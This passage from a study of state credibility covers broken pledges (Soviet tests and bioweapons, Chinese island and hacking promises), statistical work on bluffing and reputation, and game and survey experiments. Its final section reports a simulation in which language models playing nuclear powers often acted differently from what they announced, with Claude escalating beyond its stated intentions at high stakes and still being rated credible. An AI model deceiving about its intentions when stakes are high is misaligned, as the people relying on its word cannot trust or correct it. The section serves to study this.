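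The senators who approved the treaty were not relying on Soviet honesty. In a debate on 11 September (*Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963, CIA files), Senator Vance Hartke said that America's adversaries had "broken treaties virtually as fast as they have made them". He expected them to break this one too, but supported it because even a short pause in fallout would be worthwhile.

Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said that the moratorium had consisted of unilateral statements and that breaking it was regrettable but "somewhat different from a violation of a treaty". People who believed Moscow always cheated cited a list according to which it had broken 50 of 52 agreements. Fulbright pointed out that some of these breaches were minor, such as a postponed grant to Yugoslavia, and that there had been few serious ones since Stalin's death in 1953. The Soviet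 Union had kept the treaties that served its interests, including those on Austria and Antarctica.

He thought the new treaty did so as well, partly because the tests of 1961 and 1962 had convinced Soviet scientists that they had roughly caught up. If he was right, breaking one pledge had made the next one easier for the Soviet Union to keep. His reasoning is close to Daryl Press's "current calculus", in which a state's present interests matter more than its record.

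Kennedy also made sure that the United States would not depend on Soviet good faith. In his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), he promised to continue underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories strong, improve detection and stay ready to test in the atmosphere if the Soviet Union did. The treaty is good evidence that states can keep a restraint pledge without inspectors on the ground, but poor evidence that a reputation for honesty kept them to it, because cheating would have been easy to see and would have gained little that underground testing could not provide.

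The Soviet Union later kept a more demanding pledge for a time. In 1985 it announced another halt to all its nuclear tests, and the *Los Angeles Times*'s *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests* reported that Moscow might cancel the halt if the United States did not join. The United States kept testing, but the Soviet Union did not resume for about a year and a half. In 1986 it even let American scientists set up seismic instruments near its main test site.

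### The hidden biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, contains a much broader pledge. Its members promise "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

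Around 1973 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian network of pharmaceutical institutes and factories. Its scientists developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy director, later recalled that his colleagues had never believed President Nixon's truthful announcement in 1969 that the United States was giving up its own biological weapons.

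In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly questioned the Soviet Union about the outbreak the following year. Soviet officials replied that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, and in 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to defend this account, which some eminent American scientists found plausible. Outsiders argued for more than a decade about whether the Soviet Union had breached the Biological Weapons Convention.

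Better evidence came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described its work. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush raised the matter privately with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whom they did not want to weaken at home. When British and American experts visited several sites in January 1991, their hosts denied that there was any weapons work.

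Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. He banned such work by decree and said that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Russia declared to the United Nations that year that the offensive programme had run from 1946 to March 1992. Alibek moved to the United States in the same year and supplied much more detail.

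Guisinger and Smith's model, in which a new leader can start with a clean record, may help explain why Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme when Gorbachev had not. Yeltsin could blame a government that no longer existed, although he had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory there. Later Russian governments have backed away from the admission and insist that Russia complies with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the US State Department says that Russia still has an offensive programme.

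It is unclear what the Soviet Union gained. It had weapons that its rivals had given up and were poorly prepared to defend against. But it never used them in war, and because it kept them secret, they could not deter anyone.

The violation did little wider diplomatic damage. The United States had openly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention throughout the 1980s, yet in 1987 the two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. In July 1991, almost two years after Pasechnik defected, they signed a treaty to reduce their long-range nuclear weapons. Both agreements provided for extensive on-site inspection. American negotiators had wanted inspection since the 1950s, so we cannot attribute these provisions to the biological programme, although suspicions about the programme can only have strengthened the negotiators' case.

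The effect on biological weapons diplomacy is clearer. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on visits to one another's non-military biological sites. The visits stopped within a few years because the governments could not agree about access to military sites. Meanwhile, the convention's members had asked experts to study how they might verify compliance, with the Soviet and Iraqi programmes in mind. They then negotiated an inspection agreement until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

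### Two promises in the Rose Garden

On 25 September 2015, Xi Jinping spoke beside President Obama in the White House Rose Garden about China's construction of artificial islands in the Spratlys, a group of reefs in the South China Sea that China and several of its neighbours claim. He said through an interpreter that the construction did not target any country and that China "does not intend to pursue militarization".

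By then China had created most of the new land, and commercial satellites were photographing it regularly. In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a project at a Washington research institute, published images that appeared to show anti-aircraft guns on all seven Chinese-held reefs. In May 2018 American news reports said that China had placed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three largest. These three also have long runways and hangars for fighter aircraft, so China can use them to watch and threaten ships and aircraft far from its mainland.

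Chinese officials say that the weapons on the islands are limited and necessary for self-defence, and that American naval patrols are what militarises the sea. Three months before Xi spoke, the foreign ministry had already said that the islands would serve "necessary military defense" as well as civilian purposes. On this reading, Xi promised not to turn the islands into bases for attack. He also stated an intention, which is weaker than an undertaking, and did not define militarisation. But few of his listeners can have understood him to mean that missiles were acceptable.

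American officials treated the Spratly statement as a broken promise. In May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise, and in September 2020 the State Department marked the statement's fifth anniversary by saying that China's Communist Party does not honour its commitments. This accused the party of dishonesty in general, but relations had by then deteriorated over trade, Hong Kong and the pandemic, so we cannot tell how much the Spratly statement contributed to the accusation. China's neighbours kept negotiating with it about a code of conduct for the South China Sea, and complained mainly about the islands themselves.

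In the other promise, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement did not cover spying for national security. Hackers who steal a jet engine design could be serving an air force, an aircraft company or both, so even a complete record of the theft might not show that a government had broken the promise.

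Hacking was also much harder to observe than activity on the reefs. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it linked to China had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Some of the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect.

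In early 2018 American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese hacking of private companies remained well below its level before the agreement. By November a senior official at the National Security Agency was saying that China had gone well beyond the agreement's terms. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with helping the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, steal data from more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies. Britain, Australia and other allies supported the accusation. China's foreign ministry called it a fabrication and said that the government had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. The two men have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

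Both assessments from 2018 may have been right, and China may have complied for a time or in part. The pledge may have been worth having even if China later broke it. Britain obtained a similar promise from Xi in October 2015, and the G20, a group of large economies, adopted the principle a month later. When the United States lost confidence in China's promise to it, it turned to criminal charges and to tariffs in 2018, which it justified partly by citing cyber theft. It did not ask for inspectors, who could not realistically have searched every computer in China.

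### How quickly others saw each breach

| Pledge | Type of breach | Time until strong public evidence | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet test moratorium | Open withdrawal | Within a day of the first test | Who was to blame |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Secret | 17 years after the treaty took effect | Whether Russia stopped in 1992 |
| Spratly Islands | Disputed meaning | About 15 months after the pledge | Whether defensive weapons count |
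| Commercial hacking | Disputed conduct and meaning | About three years after the pledge | Who did it, and for whose benefit |
| 1963 test ban | Broadly kept | Often soon after a leak | Whether leaks were violations |

How quickly a violation was discovered depended mainly on what the pledge had forbidden. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is visible from other continents, and a runway is visible from space. Xi made both of his promises on the same day to the same audience, so his reputation for honesty was the same for each. But outsiders could check the promise about the reefs by looking at photographs, while for the one about hacking they depended on intelligence agencies and security firms. The biological programme took longest to expose, and it would have taken longer still if Pasechnik had not defected and the Soviet Union had survived.

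Observing a state's conduct did not always settle whether it had broken its pledge. The evidence from the Spratlys is better than the evidence about hacking, but China can still dispute what its president meant. More precise wording would have made that harder. It would have helped less with the hacking agreement, which was already fairly precise but depended on a motive that outsiders could not observe.

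Like the failed threats, these pledges are an unrepresentative sample, because they include only those whose breach was discovered. In 1978, a historian would have counted the Soviet pledge to give up biological weapons as kept, because the programme that violated it had not yet been exposed.

Some weapons are also easier for inspectors to find than others. At the 1955 Geneva summit, Eisenhower told the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, that no inspector could find 500 atomic bombs if the United States wished to hide them. He thought airfields, long-range bombers and missile factories were too large to hide.

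## Statistical studies of past bluffs and later credibility

Historians mostly study crises and broken pledges that went wrong. A researcher who counts every recorded dispute over a long period can also include threats that worked, and can compare how rivals treated states that had recently bluffed with how they treated states that had not. Sartori does this in "Evidence That Honesty Matters", a part of *Deterrence by Diplomacy*.

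Her main statistical chapter tests how a defender's record affects the escalation of a dispute. The next chapter looks at two earlier decisions, the challenger's to begin a militarized dispute and the defender's to attempt deterrence. She also examines the military balance, and whether the states are major powers, share a border or are democracies. She takes the results as support for the claim in *The Might of the Pen* that a state caught bluffing is less likely to attain its goals in the near future.

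Her theory predicts the direction of this effect but not its size, which depends on how much states lose by going to war and how long others remember. In her solved example, the gap between defenders who are believed and known bluffers could be much smaller with different numbers.

### What an honest concession should do

Sartori's theory and a theory based on resolve both predict that states do worse after backing down, so that finding alone would not be enough to support Sartori. The two theories make different predictions about a state that gives way without having threatened to fight.

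| What a state did in its last dispute | If rivals care about honesty | If rivals care about resolve | If rivals look only at present power and interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave way without a threat | Its next threat works normally or better | Its next threat works worse | No effect |
| Threatened, then gave way | Its next threat works worse | Its next threat works worse | No effect |
| Threatened, then fought | Its next threat works normally or better | Its next threat works better | No effect |

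In Sartori's model, an honest concession preserves a government's reputation for honesty but does not improve it. It could improve that reputation if rivals are unsure how truthful the government is, because each time the government says it will not fight and then does not, they have a little more reason to believe it.

The first row is therefore the most relevant. A good test would compare how well the next threat worked for states that had conceded without making a threat and for states that had threatened and then conceded.

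### Backing down and new disputes

In 2015, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested reputation for resolve with a standard list of 2,332 militarized incidents between 1816 and 2001. The list includes threats, displays of force and border violations as well as fighting. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one started a dispute with the other and whether the target had recently backed down.

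They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and a good one if it had used force and won. They left out outcomes that observers could interpret either way, such as a compromise or a military defeat. Egypt, for instance, lost the Yom Kippur War of 1973 but gained politically, partly because it had been willing to fight a stronger opponent. The measure of a bad reputation starts at 1 in the year after a country yields and falls by 0.1 each year, reaching zero after a decade.

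A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Some of this gap arises because countries in many disputes have more chances both to yield and to be challenged. After Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo allowed for the number of disputes a country had been in, a country that had recently yielded was still more than twice as likely to face a challenge. The effect was smaller than that of many traditional measures of power, but slightly larger than the difference between a pair of countries that includes a full autocracy and a pair of full democracies. It also held in a second dataset of crises and when they compared each pair of countries only with itself over time.

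Winning also made a challenge less likely, but the effect was smaller. A country that had not fought and won in the past ten years was 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than one that had done so the year before.

This is good evidence that backing down is followed by further challenges, but it does not fully show that reputation is the reason. A government may yield because its army is in poor shape or its public is tired of war, and rivals who see this may challenge it again regardless of its record. Comparing each pair of countries with itself over time controls for lasting differences between countries, but not for temporary weaknesses like these.

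Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's group of countries that yielded also mixes the first two rows of the table, because it includes both countries that threatened or displayed force before giving way and countries that did neither. Suppose half of them had threatened first, and only those faced a higher risk of a new challenge afterward. Their risk would have to triple for the group's average to double. The published result cannot show whether this happened, because the study was about resolve. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say that it leaves open how far reputations for honesty carry over. The dispute data record how far each side went, so a researcher could split the group. However, the records would not show whether a country that made no threat had honestly said it would not fight or had kept quiet.

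A doubling would be surprising if honesty were the only factor. In Sartori's solved example, challengers attack in 77 percent of disputes when the defender is believed and in 91 percent when it is ignored, an increase of less than a fifth. This comparison is somewhat unfair to her, since a challenger appears in every period of her model and the rate has little room to rise.

### Looking before the crisis

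Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also explain why Press and Mercer, who studied what officials said during crises, found so little sign of reputation. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already formed a view of how much their opponent cares about the issue, based partly on its past behaviour. During the crisis they discuss what is new, such as troop movements and messages. They may say "Britain has little interest in these islands" without mentioning the retreats that led them to think so. Comparing the influence of reputation with that of interests is therefore a mistake, because reputation helps to determine beliefs about interests.

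Their example is Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. Before the invasion, the Argentine foreign minister, Costa Méndez, reasoned that since the Suez crisis of 1956 Britain had always made a deal over colonial questions and not used force, most recently in Rhodesia. After the invasion, Argentine officials kept saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but a historian who read only the papers from the crisis would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered. (Britain did fight, and it retook the islands.)

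The argument applies to honesty too. If American officials had stopped trusting China's word by the summer of 1950, they had no need to mention Taiwan when they dismissed Zhou Enlai's warning in October, so their silence about it is weaker evidence against Sartori than it seems. But the same reasoning could explain away missing evidence in any archive, so the case for reputation has to rest on patterns such as the rise in new challenges.

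### Broken alliances

Alliances offer a closer measure of whether governments keep their word, because an alliance is a written promise and other governments can see whether an ally joins when war comes. Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied alliances instead of crises partly because crises are an unrepresentative sample. He found that how leaders had acted when they had an opportunity to honour a commitment affected both whether they formed new alliances and how they fared in disputes. Kimball and Alatassi (2009), in *Previous commitments & future promises*, accept that reputation plays a role but object that Gibler does not consider how power and democracy change its effect on alliances.

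However, a state that breaks an alliance may have meant its promise when it signed. Between 1816 and 1944, states were more likely to abandon an ally when their power or their way of making policy had changed since signing. Major powers and non-democracies also broke alliances more often, perhaps because they suffered less for it. If so, the measured penalty comes disproportionately from the states that suffer least, and may understate the penalty for others.

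In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) try to account for the circumstances in which a state breaks a promise. In their theory, a violation is informative only if a reliable state would not have committed it, so states should give less weight to a promise broken in "harder times". Their unreliability score counts a violation more heavily when few other states in the region are breaking their promises. Malta scored 81 for a single violation in 1987, while Mali scored 6 for a single violation in 1960. Germany had broken four alliances by 1941, when many European states were doing the same, and scored 86.

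The appendix to *How International Reputation Matters* compares this score with a plain count of violations, using 4,794 observations of a state in a given year. The plain count predicts new alliances only weakly, and once the analysis allows for the time since a state's last new alliance, the relationship is no longer statistically significant. The score, by contrast, predicts fewer new alliances whichever controls are present. Its published coefficient is −0.01 for each point, so the 75 points between Malta and Mali would cut the odds of a new alliance in a given year by roughly half. (The coefficient is rounded to two decimal places, so the true figure could be a good deal larger or smaller.)

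Other governments, then, seem to consider why a state broke its word, unlike the challengers in Sartori's model. This probably makes the penalty fairer, but it also gives governments a reason to prepare excuses, because a state that can plausibly blame hard times or say its rival cheated first will expect a smaller penalty.

Unreliable states do not lose all their partners either. *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation* argues that governments weigh a potential ally's record along with their other immediate concerns. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, summarizing this research in *When the World's at Stake* (War on the Rocks), report that countries that uphold their alliances are more sought after and get better terms. Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, compare signing with a state that has broken its word to buying a risky share. An investor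 can limit the damage by holding many other shares, and a government can do the same by bringing the unreliable partner into an alliance with many members, so that one desertion matters less. They find that unreliable states are more likely to end up in such alliances, and that governments with unreliable partners sign more alliances overall. They also cite Mattes, who found that states write more precise treaties, with closer military ties, when a partner has been unreliable before.

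In Sartori's model, a state caught bluffing cannot be believed at all for a time, whereas in the alliance studies it can still make agreements, but worse ones. The United States treated the Soviet Union much as the alliance studies describe after 1961, when it refused another uninspected moratorium on nuclear tests but went on negotiating.

### Presidential statements

None of these studies measures what governments said. Roseanne McManus's *Fighting words* (2014) uses content analysis to rate how much resolve American presidents expressed in public statements during militarized disputes. The United States was more likely to prevail when its president had spoken more firmly. It is hard to tell whether the firm statements contributed to this success, because presidents may speak most firmly when they already expect to win.

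In a later book, McManus adds that firm statements coerce adversaries only when the president has enough physical and political ability to act on them. This fits the view that rivals judge threats by present power and interests. It also fits Sartori's theory, in which a threat works by convincing a challenger that the defender is more likely to fight, since a threat can do little to convince the challenger if the defender plainly cannot fight. Testing the role of honesty with this kind of data would require checking whether a president's firm words worked less well after the United States had failed to act on earlier ones.

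### How far a bad record spreads

If lying to one rival did not damage a government's credibility with others, the value of credibility, V, would depend only on its future dealings with that rival. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested whether a reputation for resolve carries over to other countries by leaving out the country to which a state had yielded. The state was still about 60 percent more likely than normal to be challenged by the remaining countries, compared with more than 100 percent when they included every country. Observers therefore learn from disputes they took no part in, but less than the participants do.

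The subject of the dispute matters more. A country that had yielded over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Yielding over other matters had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect was not quite statistically significant. Part of the large effect of yielding over territory may reflect disputes that were never fully settled, since a neighbour that gains some territory often wants more.

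*International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori 2016) offers an explanation of why reputations for resolve carry over mainly to the same adversary, the same region or a similar kind of dispute. Sartori's model has two disputes in a row. In each, a challenger makes an offer, and the defender accepts it or fights. The defender's willingness to fight is either high or low, and it stays the same from the first dispute to the second with some probability.

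Suppose a challenger and a defender dispute a prize worth 10. War is worth 2 to a weakly motivated defender, 4 to a strongly motivated one, and nothing to the challenger. The challenger can offer 4, which any defender accepts, and keep 6, or offer 2, which only a weakly motivated defender accepts, and keep 8. The low offer is better when the chance that the defender is strongly motivated is under 25 percent. If the defender has just shown itself to be weakly motivated, the challenger will make the low offer in the next dispute only if there is more than a 75 percent chance that the defender's motivation is unchanged. If the disputes are so different that the chance is lower, the earlier retreat makes no difference.

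She says the statistical findings cannot serve as a test of the model because she knew of them before she built it. The model also implies that if states expect a later dispute to have much higher stakes, they may be unable to build a reputation beforehand. A state with low resolve would give up too much by revealing it, so it rejects every offer the challenger is willing to make.

The evidence is mixed on whether reputations attach to leaders or to states. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a record of yielding raised the chance of a challenge about as much after the responsible leader had left office as before. That would suit a pledge that has to outlast the leader who gave it, because a successor could not start afresh. But in the appendix on alliances, a leader's own unreliability also predicts fewer new alliances. The more recent *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* reports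 growing agreement among scholars that reputations attach to both states and leaders, and adds that leaders may earn theirs through what they do at home. Soviet officials, for example, were impressed when President Reagan dismissed striking air traffic controllers in 1981.

How long disbelief lasts also matters. In the alliance data, a state's chance of gaining a new ally drops after a violation and then recovers over about 15 years. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo chose their ten-year decline in advance, though they also tried others. Suppose being believed is worth 10 a year to a government with a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows how V changes if disbelief fades and spreads in similar ways.

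| How others respond after a state is caught | V |
|---|---|
| Everyone ignores it for ten years | 59 |
| Everyone's disbelief fades evenly over 15 years | 47 |
| Everyone's disbelief fades evenly over ten years | 37 |
| The same, but outsiders, who account for nine-tenths of its dealings, react 60 percent as strongly | 24 |
| The same, but only on one subject, which makes up a quarter of its dealings | 6 |

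With an even chance of being caught, the government would forgo a gain from lying of up to 29 in the top row but only 3 in the bottom row. These figures are based on a pattern found for resolve and alliances, but distrust of a liar may spread more widely than doubts about a state's nerve. A retreat over one island depends partly on that island, whereas a lie may seem to reflect the character of the person who told it. None of these studies measures that difference.

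### What the counts cannot show

Successful bluffs do less harm to these studies than one might expect. A bluff that no rival discovered could not have damaged the state's reputation, so a researcher who codes that state as honest records how its rivals saw it. Correcting the coding with documents released decades later would make the test worse. But data coded this way cannot show how often states lie or how often they benefit from lying.

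The selection of disputes is a bigger problem. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) examines a disagreement about how often threats made during a crisis succeed. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 cases in which one state tried to protect another from attack. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten of these cases and found at most two successes. Fearon's explanation is that challengers choose whom to confront. If a defender already looks likely to fight, only challengers who care a great deal about what is at stake will start a crisis, and they are the hardest to turn back.

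Studying only crises can hide the benefit of credibility. Using the costs and odds from Sartori's solved example, suppose rivals think one defender has a 60 percent chance of fighting and another a 10 percent chance, and that challengers start a crisis only if they would attack given that estimate. About 34 percent of challengers leave the first defender alone, but only 4 percent leave the second alone. Each defender then makes a threat, which raises the estimates to 70 and 40 percent. The first defender's threat is more credible, but it turns back only 13 percent of the remaining challengers, while the second's turns back 16 percent. Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that credibility does not help, but when the challengers who never started a crisis are included, the first defender deters 43 percent and the second 20 percent.

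A reputation for honesty could therefore have much of its effect before any dispute enters the data. For this reason, Sartori's chapter on decisions to begin disputes is important, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo count new challenges instead of crisis outcomes. Statistical models can also account for both sides' choices. Signorino and Tarar (2006) did this for cases of attempted deterrence and contradicted many of Huth and Russett's earlier findings. They also found that the chance that deterrence succeeds need not steadily rise or fall as a factor such as the balance of forces changes.

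Coding a bluff is harder than coding a retreat, because a bluff depends on what a government intended. Huth and Russett judged intentions from statements and troop movements, while Lebow and Stein wanted documents and the judgement of historians. Lebow and Stein threw out most of the cases they rejected because they doubted that either side had seriously meant to attack or defend. In his earlier *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, Fearon complains that models of crises often rest on things researchers cannot observe, such as private information, which makes them hard to test with simple measures.

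Data on who won a dispute may be misleading because common datasets mix victories won by brute force with victories won by threats, according to scholars quoted in Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come From Democracies* (2012). These scholars examined more than 200 threats issued between 1918 and 2001 that demanded a target change its behaviour, and found that democracies' threats were no more effective than others. Sartori would expect this, since nothing in her model depends on voters, but the result does not show that a state's record matters.

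Coding mistakes make a real effect hard to find. If known bluffers' threats failed 91 percent of the time and other states' threats failed 69 percent of the time, a researcher would need about 48 threats from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If half of the supposed bluffers had actually changed their minds, and rivals had understood this and believed their later threats as much as other states' threats, the gap would shrink from 22 points to 11, and the researcher would need about 240 threats from each group.

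## Experiments on whether people and models punish broken words

Researchers who study past disputes have to guess whether a government that backed down had been bluffing, and whether its rivals thought so. Experimenters can randomly assign a player a record of honesty or dishonesty, decide who sees it, and watch how others treat the player's next statement. But the players are usually students or survey respondents with at most a few dollars at stake.

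### Threats that carried no penalty

In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had 16 undergraduates play defenders and 16 play challengers. Each defender faced eight challengers in turn. A challenger could challenge or stay out, and a challenged defender could fight or back down. One defender in three was "strong" and earned more by fighting. The others were "weak" and earned 160 points by backing down and 70 by fighting. Either kind earned 300 if the challenger stayed out. Challengers knew the odds of facing a strong defender and could see how the defender had answered earlier challenges, but they didn't know which kind they faced.

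The students played this game five times without communicating. In the next five games, defenders had to tell each challenger whether they would fight. Only that challenger saw the message, and the two met once in each game, so a defender who broke a threat lost nothing. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every challenger should ignore the threat.

Defenders threatened in 91 percent of cases, but challengers did not ignore the threats. Without messages, 83 percent of the first challengers went ahead, compared with 38 percent after a threat. This is a large response to a message that nearly everyone sends, because hearing a threat could raise the probability that a defender was strong only from 33 to 37 percent, even if every strong defender threatened.

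Weak defenders also tended to act on their threats. On average, they fought the first challenger 16 percentage points more often than when they could not send messages, though with so few players the difference is only borderline significant. Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may have shown that the defender understood the game, or that some people dislike going back on their word. Either way, talk changed behaviour without any reputation for honesty to support it. So a government's belief in a rival's statement does not by itself show that reputation is the reason.

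By the third challenger, the threats no longer deterred challengers, probably because they could now judge defenders by what they had done. Once a defender had backed down, 95 percent of challengers went ahead when there were no messages and 85 percent did so after a threat, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In Tingley and Walter's experiment, later challengers saw that a defender had backed down, but not whether it had first threatened to fight. They therefore could not tell an honest concession from a called bluff, the distinction that separates Sartori's theory from one based on resolve. Showing them the earlier messages would have tested her theory directly.

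### Games in which players had a record

Bracht and Feltovich (2009) compared the influence of words and past conduct in a trust game, in which one player decides whether to hand money to another, who can share the proceeds or keep them. Some players saw what their partner had done in the previous round, some received a message from the partner, and some got both. Seeing past conduct made cooperation substantially more common, while messages had little effect.

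Wilson and Sell (1997), in *Liar, Liar*, studied a game in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Players contributed more when they could both announce their plans and see what others had done before than when they could do only one of these, but they contributed most when they could do neither. One possible reason is that players who see others break their announcements stop contributing, whereas players who see nothing can keep hoping that others will contribute. If so, exposing lies can reduce cooperation as well as protect it.

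Tingley and Walter also describe a bargaining experiment by Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003) that dealt more directly with lying. One player proposed how to divide a sum, and the two did not fully know what each would get if they failed to agree. Players who lied did better in the short run, but their partners punished them in later rounds. This supports the idea that people hold lies against the speaker. However, the same pair played together repeatedly, so the punishers were the people who had been deceived, whereas in Sartori's model the punishment must come from states that had no part in the original dispute.

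Her argument also depends on governments foreseeing the penalty and caring about it. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, tested this kind of foresight about reputations for resolve. Princeton students played the same game without messages, and defenders faced either four or eight challengers. With eight, a weak defender has more to gain from an early show of strength. In theory, it should always fight if any of the first three challenges, and none of them should challenge.

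More than 80 percent of the first challengers went ahead in both versions, and most weak defenders backed down. About half still backed down after playing the game four times. Defenders who expected eight challengers were no more willing to fight the first one than those who expected four. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation.

Defenders who backed down against the first challenger were making a mistake. Fighting instead loses 90 points, but every later challenger who stays away as a result is worth an extra 140, so deterring just one more than makes up for the loss. Challengers were more likely to challenge defenders who had backed down before, and these defenders earned less in later rounds. But some students looked only at the current round. One advised future players to "pick whatever option gives you 160 every time".

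The students gave some weight to the future, since weak defenders chose to fight just 8 percent of the time when each defender faced only one challenger. But they do not seem to have worked out how much the future was worth. V, the value of credibility, is based on the assumption that a government does this calculation roughly correctly. A leader who does not might break a pledge that concern for reputation should have led them to keep, or keep one when breaking it would have been more advantageous.

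### Surveys about a country's record

Survey experimenters replace the game with a story, change one or two details at random, and compare the answers. Cebul and colleagues did this in March 2018 with 1,028 American adults, whom they asked to imagine advising the US government in 2025. In the story, China demands that the United States recognise the Chinese claim to islands that Japan administers. China promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and threatens American forces in the region if it refuses.

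Half of the respondents read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands, and the other half read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Cebul and colleagues also varied which side was militarily stronger in the region.

On a scale from 0 to 4, average belief in China's assurance was 1.72 when it had pressed Vietnam and 2.06 when it had kept the agreement. The difference of 0.34 is just over a quarter of a standard deviation. Chinese military superiority reduced belief by about 0.18, so in this scenario a good record more than offset the effect of superior strength. Respondents were also about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand when China had kept its agreement.

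The record had almost no effect on whether respondents believed China's threat. If they had concluded that China generally means what it says, they should have found the threat more believable too. They seem to have learned something narrower, that China stops when it gets what it asked for. A kept agreement may also have made China look both more honest and less aggressive, with opposite effects on the threat that cancelled out. The result supports a reputation for restraint, but it is weak evidence for a reputation for honesty that carries over from one kind of statement to another.

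### Who inherits the record

McGillivray and Smith (2005), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, extend their theory of punishing the leader who cheated to a noisy prisoner's dilemma, in which chance can obscure what a partner did. The theory works only if foreigners distinguish the leader from the country.

In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, Renshon, Dafoe and Huth tested whether people make this distinction. In 2014 they recruited 1,804 Americans through an online marketplace for small jobs. Each read about a dispute between "Country A" and "Country B" and estimated how likely A was to back down. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in the last two disputes, whether its leader had changed since then, how much control the leader had over foreign policy, and which country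 was stronger.

Respondents on average put the chance that A would stand firm this time at 35 percent if it had backed down before and 80 percent if it had stood firm before. The balance of power did not change the size of this gap, which is hard to reconcile with Press's view that people judge credibility by present power and interests.

When a country's leader had complete control of foreign policy, a record of standing firm added 51 points if the same leader was still in office and 28 points, more than half as much, if there was a new one. This 23-point difference fell to 16 points when the leader had very little control.

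In a second survey, Renshon and colleagues replaced the two invented countries with a detailed confrontation between the United States and Iran. A firm record added 34 points on average instead of 45. Keeping the same leader added 11 points if the leader was influential and 5 if not. People who already have opinions about a country seem to rely less on the record the researchers give them, but they do not ignore it.

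These respondents blamed or credited both the country and the leader, whereas Guisinger and Smith's theory compares the two as alternatives. If disbelief in a liar followed the same pattern as doubts about resolve, a country with an all-powerful leader would still suffer about 55 percent of the penalty after he left. A V of 59 would fall to about 32. That would give a successor some reason to keep an inherited pledge, but the survey did not involve promises, so applying the 55 percent figure to honesty is only a guess.

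### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have recently put language models in similar situations. These simulations can show what a strategy looks like when played out, and they matter directly if officials come to rely on such models for advice. They are not evidence of how governments behave, because a model has no country to lose or election to face, its training text includes much of what people have written about deterrence and bluffing, and its behaviour depends heavily on the instructions it receives.

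In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The three models, which newer ones have since overtaken, played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, a model forecast its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The announcement was not binding, so Payne could measure how often the models' words matched their actions.

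Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their announcements 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini's matched half the time. At low levels of conflict, Claude's matched 84 percent of the time. Once the conflict reached nuclear levels, Claude usually went further than it had announced, in 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level ones. In Sobel's theory, an ill-disposed speaker behaves similarly, staying honest until the stakes are high enough.

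Claude's opponents do not seem to have held this against it. They rated it highly credible 51 percent of the time and not credible 8 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 received almost the same ratings, 52 and 9 percent, although it had often been restrained in what it said and did. Gemini, whose actions differed from its announcements at every level, received each rating 21 percent of the time. Claude also won eight of its 12 games against the other models, while Gemini won four. We cannot conclude from so few games that Claude won because of its selective honesty, but opponents noticed constant unreliability much more than unreliability only at the most important moments.

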